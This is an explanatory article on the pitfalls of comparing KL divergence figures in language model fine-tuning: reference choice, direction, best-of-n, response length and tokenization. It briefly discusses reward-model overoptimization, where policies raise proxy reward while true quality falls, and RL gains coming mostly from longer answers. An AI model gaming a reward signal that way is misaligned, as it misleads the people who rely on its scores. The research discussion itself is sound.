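# Why KL divergence values are hard to compare across models, tasks and sequence lengths

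## What a KL divergence figure says about a language model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Once a language model can write competent text, developers train it further so that people prefer its answers. They routinely report the KL divergence between the model after this further training and the model before it. A figure of zero means that the two models give every response the same probability, and a larger figure means that training has changed the model more. Researchers also plot answer quality against KL divergence to find the point at which more training starts to make the answers worse.

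### Policy, reference model and reward model

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. A program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the ending token. If the model gives the first token a probability of 0.5, the second 0.4 and the ending token 0.9, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Long responses have very small probabilities, so software adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

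A language model can be treated as a probability distribution over the responses it could give to a prompt. Researchers call the model they are tuning the *policy*, written π, and the fixed model from which they measure its change the *reference model*, written π_ref. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference is most often a model already trained to follow instructions, though it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of training. The KL figure depends on which reference is used. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a training penalty that measures KL from the previous round's policy instead of the original. This weakens the constraint, because the policy can stay close to its predecessor in every round and still end up far from the original.

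A *reward model* is a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes one built for summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers saw two summaries of the same post and chose the better one, and the reward model was trained to predict their choice. Its score is then used in place of labelers' judgments while the policy trains, because having people judge every summary the policy writes would be impractical.

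### The average log-ratio

For any single response y to a prompt x, the *log-ratio* is log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. It is positive when the policy makes the response more likely than the reference model does, and negative when it makes it less likely. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over responses drawn from the policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

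With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*; with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, and one nat is 1.4427 bits.

Suppose a user asks which pet to get, and the model can only answer "dog", "cat" or "parrot". Training has made "parrot" a much more likely answer than it was before.

| Answer | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio (nats) | Policy × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.099 | −0.220 |
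| Cat | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.405 | −0.081 |
| Parrot | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.792 | 1.075 |

The last column adds up to 0.774 nats, or 1.117 bits. Two of the three log-ratios are negative, but KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. KL depends only on the probabilities, so the same shift has the same KL whether it makes the advice about parrots better or worse.

In 1951, Kullback and Leibler, after whom the measure is named, treated the log-ratio as the information that a single draw provides for telling one distribution from the other, as QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures* recounts. A figure of 0.774 nats therefore means that an observer who sees one answer from the parrot-loving policy, without knowing which model wrote it, gains on average 0.774 nats of evidence for the right model. This multiplies the odds in favor of that model by about 2.2 (taking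 the geometric mean).

A real model has too many possible responses to list as the table does, so researchers estimate the average. They sample responses from the policy, compute each model's log-probability for each response, and average the differences over responses and then over prompts. The result is the *sequence KL*, or K, which is measured over whole responses and not divided by length. K also depends on the choice of prompts. If we add a second pet-shop question for which both models assign the same probabilities to every response, K over the two prompts falls to 0.387 nats, although neither model has changed.

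KL divergence also depends on the order of the two models. Swapping them means averaging over the reference model's answers and inverting the ratio, which gives KL(π_ref ‖ π) = 0.602 nats for the same table. The difference between the two directions is modest here, but it has no upper limit. If the policy never answered "dog", and instead answered "cat" with probability 0.4 and "parrot" with probability 0.6, KL(π ‖ π_ref) would rise to 1.19 nats, while KL(π_ref ‖ π) would become infinite because the reference model often answers "dog".

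A commenter on the LessWrong post *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence* illustrated the same asymmetry with two curves, one with a single peak and one with two. The KL is low when averaged over the single-peaked curve, because the two-peaked curve also has a peak there, but high when averaged over the two-peaked curve, because the single-peaked curve doesn't cover the second peak.

Most papers on tuning language models report KL(π ‖ π_ref), called the *reverse* KL. It grows quickly when the policy puts substantial probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. But Lambert describes 2026 work in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal relate how much a model forgets of its earlier skills to the KL with the starting model first. "KL from the initial model" can therefore refer to different quantities in different papers. KL is not a distance in the mathematical sense,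 although people loosely call it one, because a distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A.

### Two ways to optimize a reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the policy itself. The policy repeatedly generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most developers also subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues gave each summary the reward model's score minus β times its log-ratio, so each nat of K lowered the reward by β on average. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. In theory, the best policy under this rule gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.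 A smaller β therefore allows more drift. In three of their runs with the same starting model and reward model, β values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 produced policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats.

*Best-of-n* doesn't change the model's weights. It draws n responses from the reference model, scores each with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. This procedure is still a policy, because it produces each response with some probability, so it also has a KL from the reference model. It needs no training, but each answer takes n times as much computation to produce. The KL also grows slowly with n, and once n is large, doubling n adds only about 0.7 nats.

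### The best-of-n formula

Researchers have to estimate K from samples when they use RL, but with best-of-n they can calculate it in advance, provided that no two responses tie. Strictly, each response must also have a negligible probability under the reference model.

We first replace each response's score with its rank u, the fraction of the reference model's responses that score no higher. The worst possible response has a rank near 0 and the best has rank 1. The rank of a response drawn from the reference model is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. Because there are no ties, each rank belongs to one response, and comparing two policies by the ranks they produce loses no information.

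If we draw n responses independently and keep the best, its rank is at most u exactly when all n ranks are at most u, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the best response's rank is the derivative, n·uⁿ⁻¹. Since the reference density is 1, this is also the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's. With n = 8, the top-ranked response becomes eight times as likely as under the reference policy, and a response in the middle of the ranking becomes one sixteenth as likely.

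The log-ratio is then log n + (n − 1)·log u. To get K, average it over the winners. The first term is constant. The average of log u, weighted by n·uⁿ⁻¹ between 0 and 1, is −1/n. Hence:

K = log n − (n − 1)/n

If best-of-n sampling always returned the highest possible rank, the log-ratio would always be log n. Winners usually rank slightly lower, which lowers the average by just under one nat. Stiennon and colleagues used the formula for their best-of-n policies and listed 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512. The formula gives about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

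Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the familiar formula is only an upper bound when answers can repeat. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) set out the conditions for equality and derived the divergence with the two policies in reverse order, n − 1 − log n. At n = 1,000, the divergence for the same pair of policies is about 992 nats in the reverse order and 5.9 in the original order.

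The figure measures how selective the procedure was, because the formula depends only on n, not on the model, the prompt or the reward. At n = 1,000, a scoring rule that assigned each response a fixed arbitrary number would produce the same 5.9 nats as the best reward model.

### KL as an amount of optimization

That reading is why KL, first used as a training penalty, is now on the horizontal axis of so many plots. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, uses KL to measure "how much optimization we have done" and supports this with a simple case. Suppose someone samples from the reference model until a response lands in some chosen set, and keeps that one. The KL of this procedure is minus the logarithm of the set's probability. Accepting only one response in a thousand gives a KL of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and each extra bit of KL halves the fraction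 of responses accepted. The post also converts KL into an equivalent best-of-n search, and an RL policy at 10 nats looks comparable to best-of-60,000.

K is also practical because it has a fixed zero and a named unit, whereas reward scores have no natural zero and their scale varies between reward models. K tends to rise during RL, so it can be used to order a run's checkpoints. But these properties don't establish that a nat means the same thing across models, tasks and sequence lengths.

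 OpenAI's own post warns that "not all nats are equal", since best-of-n gets more out of a small KL budget than RL does.

The *overoptimization curve* made the KL axis standard. It requires both a *proxy reward*, the learned score that the policy is trained to raise, and a *gold reward*, which stands in for true quality. Stiennon and colleagues drew an early version with human judgment as the gold standard. They trained policies against one reward model with different values of β, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with further optimization the labelers' preference for them fell, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with that preference. The paper includes samples from one of the most heavily optimized policies, at a KL divergence of 250 nats.

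Human labels are too expensive for mapping such curves in detail, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels, optimized policies against the proxies by RL and by best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. Typically, the proxy reward keeps climbing while the gold reward flattens and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted their curves in terms of d = √K because K grows with the square of the change in the policy when that change is small, so its square root behaves more like a length.

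Plots of reward against KL are still used to compare methods. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new RL method with an older one by the reward each reaches at a given KL, on Reddit summaries and on single-turn dialogue. The comparison is fairly safe within one task, because both methods start from the same reference model and use the same reward model. Comparing KL values across the two tasks is less safe, because the reference model, the reward model and the kind of response all differ.

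Comparisons between publications raise the same difficulty. According to OpenAI's post, RL in settings such as summarization can typically reach around 10 nats before true quality starts to drop. The final summarization policies of Stiennon and colleagues were at 14 and 18 nats, and labelers still preferred the 18-nat policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The later reward model may have withstood more optimization, or a nat may have been a smaller step in one setup than in the other. The KL figures alone are not enough to tell, and placing them on a shared axis requires knowing when figures from two studies mean the same thing.

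## How KL adds up over a response

A summary of a Reddit post is short, whereas a model trained for mathematical reasoning can write several thousand tokens before it reaches an answer. If every token added the same amount of KL, the KL values from these two settings would differ greatly even if training had changed both models to the same degree. In practice, KL grows with response length for some kinds of training but hardly at all for others.

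### The chain rule

Because token probabilities multiply, the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Averaging that sum over the policy's responses gives the *chain rule* for KL:

K = average over responses y drawn from π of the sum, for t = 1 to T, of KL(π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y₍<t₎))

Here y₍<t₎ is the text before position t, and T is the number of tokens in the response, which varies between responses. At each position, both models assign probabilities to the next token given the same preceding text, and the term for that position is the KL between those two sets of probabilities. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) gives the rule in this form. T has to include the ending token, because the models assign a probability to it just as they do to any other token.

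Suppose a user asks whether it will rain, and the model can answer only "Yes", "Yes, definitely" or "No". The reference model starts with "Yes" with probability 0.5, and after "Yes" it stops with probability 0.9. For the policy, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. Both models always stop after "No" or "definitely".

| Answer | Reference model | Policy | Policy × log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
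| Yes | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.047 |
| Yes, definitely | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.832 |
| No | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.183 |

The last column adds up to 0.601 nats. The chain rule gives the same total position by position. The choice between "Yes" and "No" contributes 0.193 nats. The choice between stopping and adding "definitely" has a KL of 0.511 nats. It arises only after "Yes", which the policy writes 80% of the time, so it contributes 0.409 nats. About two thirds of K in this example comes from a decision about length.

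The weight of 0.8 is the policy's probability of saying "Yes". Computing the token KLs along the reference model's answers instead would change that weight to 0.5 and give a total of 0.448 nats, which is not the sequence KL in either direction. Because the weights come from the policy, an early token can raise K by leading to text on which the two models disagree more. The policy could lower its K by saying "Yes" less often, even if it kept adding "definitely" at the same rate. Tang and Munos show that a common implementation of the KL penalty, which handles each token's KL separately, misses this effect of early tokens on later ones.

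No term in the sum can be negative, so for a given policy, K over the first 100 tokens is never larger than K over the whole response. If a run cuts responses off at some limit, its K covers only the tokens up to the cut. KL never decreases with length in this narrow sense, but comparisons depend on how fast it grows.

### A constant rate and a fixed total

The simplest case is a policy that differs from its reference by the same amount at every token. If that amount is 0.05 nats, roughly the KL of turning an even choice between two tokens into a 66–34 choice, then K is 2.5 nats for a response of 50 tokens, 25 nats for 500 tokens, and 500 nats for 10,000 tokens. A uniform shift in style might behave like this, since it would affect every sentence.

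Best-of-n behaves differently, because the upper limit on its K depends only on n and not on response length.

| Response length (tokens) | K at 0.05 nats per token | K of best-of-1,000, at most | Best-of-1,000, nats per token, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 25 | 5.9 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5.9 | 0.00059 |

With best-of-n, the per-token terms still add up over the response by the chain rule, but the number of draws caps their total, at 5.9 nats for a thousand draws. Nearly all of that KL falls in the opening sentence if the reward depends only on that sentence, while each token contributes only a little if the reward depends on details throughout a long answer. Ten-token answers may total less than 5.9 nats, because short answers are more likely to repeat among the thousand draws.

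In theory, RL with a KL penalty has a similar ceiling, because the best policy only reweights the reference model's responses by exp(score/β). If the highest and lowest possible scores are R apart, no response can have a log-ratio above R/β, so K can't exceed R/β. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a β of 0.05, the ceiling is 20 nats for an answer of any length. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, and it may also change the policy in ways that don't increase the reward. Even so, K doesn't have to be large just because a response is long, since it depends on how much of the response training has altered.

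### Where reasoning training changes a response

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, with two reasoning models that other groups trained from it by RL with verifiable rewards. In this kind of RL, a program checks whether the final answer is correct. One model was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and a looser limit on how far each update may raise a token's probability. The other, SimpleRL, was trained under tighter constraints. The team sampled 32 responses from each trained model to every problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. At each position, it gave the base model and the trained model the same preceding text and compared their next-token predictions.

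Over 83% of positions had near-zero divergence under DAPO, and over 98% did under SimpleRL. Average divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose modestly towards the end. The team links the early peak to choices about how to approach the problem, and the later rise to answer formatting and the decision to stop. Individual responses were less smooth than the average, with isolated high values throughout.

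These percentages can't be converted into nats of K. The team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's distribution with the average of the two. It is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats, while the KL at a single token has no upper limit. For the main results, the team also kept only the most likely tokens at each position, to match how the responses were sampled. Checks using estimates of the full distributions showed the same sparse pattern.

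Not all fine-tuning produces sparse changes. When the team trained the same base model by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, many more positions diverged than with RL, and the divergence stayed elevated across the whole response. A constant rate per token approximates this model better than the two RL versions, although its divergence also peaked near the start.

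In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) compared base models with versions they had trained by RL. They measured KL in both directions at each position in the RL models' responses to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. KL peaked within the first two positions and stayed small afterwards. Training had mostly made one way of opening an answer more common. The probability of the favored opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B.

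We can use those probabilities to roughly estimate how much the opening contributes to the KL. If we treat the opening as a choice between the favored one and anything else, it contributes 0.68 nats for Olmo and 1.20 nats for Qwen. The true contributions are probably somewhat larger, because this calculation ignores any change in how probability is divided among the other openings.

Such a small change can have large effects. When Wang and colleagues started the untrained Olmo model's responses with the favored two-token opening, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained by RL scored 75%.

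### From short responses to long ones

Suppose a policy differs from its reference by a total of 2 nats over the first two tokens and by 0.002 nats at every later token. Over a 50-token response, K is 2.1 nats, or 0.042 per token. Extrapolating that rate to a 10,000-token response gives 419 nats, but the actual value is 22. Applying the long response's average rate to the short one gives 0.11 nats, about a twentieth of the actual value.

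A better approximation is a fixed cost plus a rate:

K ≈ a + b·L

where L is the response length, a covers changes that occur once, such as a new opening or answer format, and b is the average KL of the remaining tokens. Short responses tell us mostly about a, and long responses mostly about b, so neither can stand in for the other.

The rate b is hard to judge from a plot. Over a response of 6,700 tokens, an average of 0.0001 nats per token would add up to about as much as the 0.68 nats from Olmo's opening, yet on a chart with a peak at the start, that tail would be indistinguishable from zero. *Sparse but Critical* includes a bound that also allows small per-token KLs to add up to a large total. It applies to a hybrid in which the base model writes the response, but the RL model picks the token wherever the KL between them exceeds some threshold. The sequence KL between this hybrid and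 the RL model is at most the threshold times the expected number of tokens the base model picks. With a threshold of 0.01 nats and 4,000 such tokens, the bound is 40 nats. The team expects the actual total to be much lower, but a KL near zero at most positions doesn't by itself make K small.

How a study defines the start of a response also matters. The Qwen team plotted divergence against position as a fraction of the response's length. A peak over the first 5% covers 25 tokens of a 500-token response and 500 tokens of a 10,000-token one, so it could still make K grow in proportion to length. Wang and colleagues counted positions in tokens, and a peak over the first two tokens adds the same amount to K for any response. Their result is stronger evidence that the start contributes a fixed amount, though it comes from two models on one kind of task. To settle how K scales, a study would need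 to compare one policy's total KL per response across prompts that call for answers of very different lengths.

### When length is part of the change

So far we have assumed that the policy makes the same kind of change over more or fewer tokens. In practice, training often changes the response length too, and K then partly measures the extra tokens.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models by RL on three tasks and recorded how long the answers became. They then tripled the weight of the KL penalty, expecting that keeping the policy closer to its starting point would also keep its answers closer to their original length.

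| Task | Before RL (tokens) | After RL | After RL with triple the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (WebGPT) | 100 | 230 | 120 |
| Technical questions (Stack) | 203 | 257 | 250 |
| Dialogue (RLCD) | 59 | 94 | 97 |

The heavier penalty prevented most of the lengthening on the first task but almost none on the other two. On WebGPT, nearly all of the improvement in reward came from writing longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the improvement remained.

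A policy can write much longer answers than the reference model with very little KL. Suppose the reference stops with probability 1/100 after every token, so that its answers average 100 tokens. A policy that stops with probability 1/230, and otherwise writes exactly as the reference does, averages 230 tokens, as on WebGPT. Each decision to continue or stop then contributes about 0.002 nats, and K comes to 0.47 nats. This total is artificially low because the reference in this example never gives stopping a high probability, whereas a real model often does when an answer is finished. If the reference would stop with probability 0.99 at some point and the policy stops there with probability 0.01, that single position has a KL of 4.5 nats.

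A change elsewhere in the response can affect length too. The opening that Wang and colleagues supplied to Olmo lengthened the model's average response from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens without changing its weights. A policy that learned only to use that opening more often would write longer responses, and its K would come entirely from the first few tokens.

Training can also shorten responses. In *DeReason* (2026), when RL started from a checkpoint that had already learned to imitate long worked solutions, high-scoring responses shrank from about 4,200 to 3,000 tokens. When it started from the base model, high-scoring responses kept their length or grew, while low-scoring ones fell below 500 tokens. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) reports that Gemma models wrote longer responses as RL went on, whereas Qwen Math models dropped repetitive steps and wrote shorter ones. K generally rises over runs like these, so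 it can go up within a single run as responses get shorter.

### Length and the log-ratio of single responses

The log-ratios behind K vary widely from one response to another. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested how much of that variation length can explain. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Their policies were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts. For each model size and checkpoint, they sampled summaries for held-out prompts and fitted

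log-ratio of a response = γ × its length in tokens + error

They then plotted R², the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for. Length explained more of the variation in weaker models, and clearly more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the other two. It also explained more when the policy had a small KL budget, meaning that training kept it close to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on simple features of the preference data, and length is one of the simplest.

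This gives some support to the idea that KL follows length, but mainly for small models and light optimization. The regression also doesn't establish why KL and length are related. The pattern could arise simply because longer responses have more token log-ratios to add up. But DPO treats β times the log-ratio as a response's reward, so a policy that has learned to favor long answers will also give them higher log-ratios. And because the fitted line has no constant term, it can't represent KL that doesn't grow with length, such as KL from a new opening.

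### A bound that grows with length

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) connects length to what a given KL allows a model to do. It measures the diversity of answers by the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt are the same or, more generally, by their average similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that repeats itself more than people do scores higher than a sample of human responses.

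They prove that this score can differ between two distributions by at most the square root of the KL. The proof starts from Pinsker's inequality, which says that no event can differ in probability between two distributions by more than √(KL/2). The diversity score depends on pairs of independent responses, and the KL between pairs is twice the KL between single responses, so the limit becomes √KL. With the chain rule, they rewrite it in terms of length:

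difference in diversity score ≤ √(L × mean per-token KL)

L is the average response length, including the ending token, and the mean per-token KL is the sequence KL divided by L. Skobelev and colleagues measure KL from the human distribution to the model, so they average over human responses. The same argument holds for KL from the model to the human distribution.

At a fixed per-token KL, the bound grows with the square root of length. But the score runs from 0 to 1, so no difference can exceed 1, and the bound is informative only while the total KL is below one nat. At 0.05 nats per token, the bound reaches 1 after 20 tokens, 5 after 500 and 22 after 10,000. For the bound to guarantee a difference of at most 0.1 at 500 tokens, the per-token KL would have to be 0.00002 nats or less. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their experiments with computer programs, which can be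 hundreds of tokens long, and they don't use the bound to interpret those results.

The bound is therefore a poor reason to expect behavior to change with the square root of length. It only limits how much behavior can change, and for most of the policies that interest researchers, that limit is larger than any possible change. This is true even for the most lightly optimized summarization policy of Stiennon and colleagues mentioned above, which has a KL of 3.8 nats.

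### KL and length in the same training run

Paired figures for KL and response length are hard to find for long reasoning runs, where they would be most useful. One reason may be that recipes such as DAPO drop the KL penalty, so the training program doesn't need to compute KL.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports both KL and response length for a run that trained a model to write factually accurate long answers. KL from the base model rose slowly and settled at around 0.005, while responses grew from about 100 to about 700 tokens.

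The 0.005 nats is much more likely to be an average per token than the sequence KL. At 700 tokens, that average would correspond to a K of about 3.5 nats. If 0.005 nats were the sequence KL, then by Pinsker's inequality the policy and the base model could differ by at most 5 percentage points in the probability of any set of responses. To raise the average length by 600 tokens, that 5% would have to be about 12,000 tokens longer than the responses they replaced.

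The increase in length alone could account for a total of that size. In the earlier example of a model that stops at random, raising the average length from 100 to 700 tokens adds 4.1 nats of KL, even if the policy changes nothing else.

The difference between the two readings is large enough to mislead anyone who compares studies. Converted to a total for the whole response, a KL of 0.005 per token is about a fifth of the 18 nats for the summarization policy of Stiennon and colleagues. Without the conversion, the policy appears to have moved 3,600 times less.

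## How the tokenizer changes the figure

Converting a per-token KL into a sequence KL requires the number of tokens, which depends on the *tokenizer*, the fixed rule that cuts text into tokens. Most current language models use *byte-pair encoding*, which starts from the individual bytes of a text (an unaccented English letter is one byte) and merges neighboring pieces according to an ordered list of rules. Developers derive the rules from a sample of text, so that common strings such as "the" become single tokens. A longer list gives a larger vocabulary and splits a text into fewer, longer tokens.

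The number of tokens also depends on how well the text matches the sample used to build the tokenizer. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Song et al., 2022) gives the example of a tokenizer built before the pandemic, which would split "covid" into several tokens.

### What re-encoding leaves unchanged

In the earlier example about rain, the model wrote "Yes, definitely" as two tokens, and the two positions contributed 0.193 and 0.409 nats to the KL. Suppose a different tokenizer has a single token for "Yes, definitely". The model makes one choice among three tokens, and that choice contributes all 0.601 nats. The average response, including the ending token, shrinks from 2.4 tokens to 2, so the per-token KL rises from 0.25 to 0.30 nats, although the probability of each answer is unchanged.

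*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that switching tokenizers leaves a model's *entropy* unchanged if every text has exactly one token sequence and every token sequence decodes to one text. Entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to its own outputs. Under that condition, switching tokenizers only relabels the outcomes, so their probabilities and any sum over them stay the same. The same argument works for KL, because a text's log-ratio contains two probabilities and re-encoding changes neither.

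Suppose a policy has a K of 6 nats over responses of 1,200 bytes:

| Tokenizer | Tokens | K (nats) | Nats per token | Nats per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes per token | 300 | 6 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 5 bytes per token | 240 | 6 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Single bytes | 1,200 | 6 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Anyone comparing the per-token figures would conclude that the policy with 5-byte tokens had moved 25% further than the one with 4-byte tokens and five times as far as the byte-level one.

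The result applies to fixed distributions over text. In practice, a developer who changes the tokenizer trains a new model, which gives texts different probabilities. The old and new models, tuned in the same way, may well end up with different values of K, though the result rules out the encoding itself as the cause.

Token boundaries affect how the total is distributed over the text. Wang, Luo and colleagues compared two models with about a billion parameters, one that predicts single bytes and one with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. They measured how many bits each model needed per byte of text, dividing each token's bits evenly among its bytes. The byte model needed less than 0.001 bits for 23.3% of the bytes and more than 4 bits for 7.4%. For the token model, the shares were 1.5% and 2.4%. Most of the difference disappeared when they averaged the byte model's bits over each token's span.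 The first bytes of a word are hard to predict and the rest are very easy, whereas a token model predicts the whole word at once.

KL probably behaves in a similar way, since the bytes after a word's first few add almost nothing when both models agree on how the word continues. The share of positions with near-zero divergence, such as the 83% and 98% that the Qwen team found in its reasoning models, would then be higher for a byte-level model trained to make the same changes.

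The invariance also requires complete texts. Developers usually limit response length in tokens, and the same limit allows different amounts of text under different tokenizers. In the table above, a cap of 240 tokens would leave the responses with 5-byte tokens whole, but cut those with 4-byte tokens at 960 bytes and those from the byte-level policy at 240 bytes. If the KL were spread evenly over the text, the measured K would be 6 nats for the whole responses, 4.8 for those cut at 960 bytes and 1.2 for those cut at 240.

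### Several spellings of one text

The assumption that every text has exactly one token sequence is false for real models. A tokenizer always encodes a given text in the same way, and *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu et al., 2025) calls this the text's *canonical* encoding. But a model generates one token at a time and can produce the same text from different tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for "thanks", yet the model could also produce "tha", "n" and "ks". Even "Hello, world" has hundreds of possible token sequences, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the text. The model is trained only on canonical encodings, but it still gives each of the others a small probability.

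The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its spellings. By the chain rule, the KL then splits into two parts:

KL over token sequences = KL over texts + average KL between the two models' choices of spelling, given the text

The average is over texts drawn from the policy. Because the last term can't be negative, the KL over token sequences is at least as large as the KL over texts. Suppose two models write the same texts with the same probabilities, but the policy always uses the canonical spelling and the reference model uses it 90% of the time for every text. The KL over texts is zero, while the KL over token sequences is log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. Training programs normally compute K from the sampled tokens, so they would report 0.105.

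Vieira and colleagues provide a way to judge how large this term could become. They prove that removing all non-canonical spellings from a model, while keeping the relative probabilities of the canonical ones, brings it closer to the true distribution by the negative logarithm of the probability that a token sequence sampled from the original model is canonical throughout. Across three GPT-2 and three Llama models, the improvement was between 0.8 and 2.0 bits per text. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 1.4 bits, which implies that about 38% of the model's samples were entirely canonical.

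If tuning only removed the unusual spellings from that model's output, its K over token sequences would be 1.4 bits, or 0.97 nats. That is close to the 1.2 nats of best-of-8, even though readers might not notice the change. Ordinary tuning probably produces a much smaller spelling term, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and inherits its habits. The 38% also comes from text that the model generated without a prompt, and responses to prompts may contain fewer odd spellings.

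A different error arises when a program saves responses as text and encodes them again before scoring. It then scores only the canonical spelling of each text, and the probabilities of canonical spellings add up to less than one. Suppose the policy and the reference model again have the same distribution over texts, but for every text the policy uses the canonical spelling 90% of the time and the reference 99%. Every log-ratio is then log(0.90/0.99), or −0.095, so the estimated KL is negative however many samples are used.

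### Models with different vocabularies

A policy and its reference model normally share a tokenizer. Researchers sometimes need to compare models that don't, for example in *distillation*, when a small model learns to imitate a larger one from another developer. The KL over texts is still well defined, since both models assign probabilities to the same texts, but the next-token KL is not, because the models choose from different lists of tokens.

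Next-token probabilities can be hard to compare even on tokens that appear in both models' vocabularies. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "111+11=12". Llama 3's tokenizer encodes the final "12" as one token, and the model will essentially never continue with "2", even though the correct answer is 122. The tokenizer has a single token for "122", so the token "12" was never followed by "2" in the training data. For a byte-level model, "2" would be the natural next step. Comparing the two models' next-token probabilities would make them appear to differ in arithmetic, when they may only differ in how they split numbers into tokens.

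For complete responses, one can get around this simply by sampling a response from the policy, decoding it to text, encoding the text with the other model's tokenizer, and adding up that model's log-probabilities. If both models use only canonical spellings, the average difference between the policy's total log-probability and the other model's is exactly the KL over texts. Position-by-position comparisons are harder. Responses cut off partway are also harder, because the cut may fall in the middle of a token.

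Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, solve this by adding up the probabilities of all canonical token sequences that cover the text so far. The last token of each sequence must start inside that text but may run past its end. Suppose a model's next token will be "12" with probability 0.5, "122" with probability 0.3 or "125" with probability 0.2. All three tokens cover the text "12", so the probability that the output begins with "12" is 1. Only the token "122" covers the text "122", so the probability that the next byte is "2" is 0.3. Using only the model's prediction after the token "12" would give zero.

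The search needs a roughly constant number of model runs per byte because it works backwards from the end of the text and reuses earlier results. The method assumes that models never produce non-canonical spellings. Phan, Amos and colleagues observed that models give these spellings very low probability at each step. This is compatible with the 38% above, because even a 0.4% chance of a non-canonical spelling at every token would leave only about 36% of 256-token texts fully canonical.

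The 2025 method extends this to other vocabularies. If one vocabulary consists of the first merges of the other, the same kind of sum gives exact probabilities with little computation. For two unrelated vocabularies, the method converts the model to bytes, then rebuilds the second tokenizer's merges one at a time, subtracting cases where a later merge would have absorbed the last token. The exact calculation can grow exponentially with the number of merges, so Phan, Khisti and Ullrich approximate it by following only the most likely continuations. They converted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to bytes and back, and the results closely matched its original token probabilities. Each query took about half a second and returned only one token's probability, not those of the whole vocabulary.

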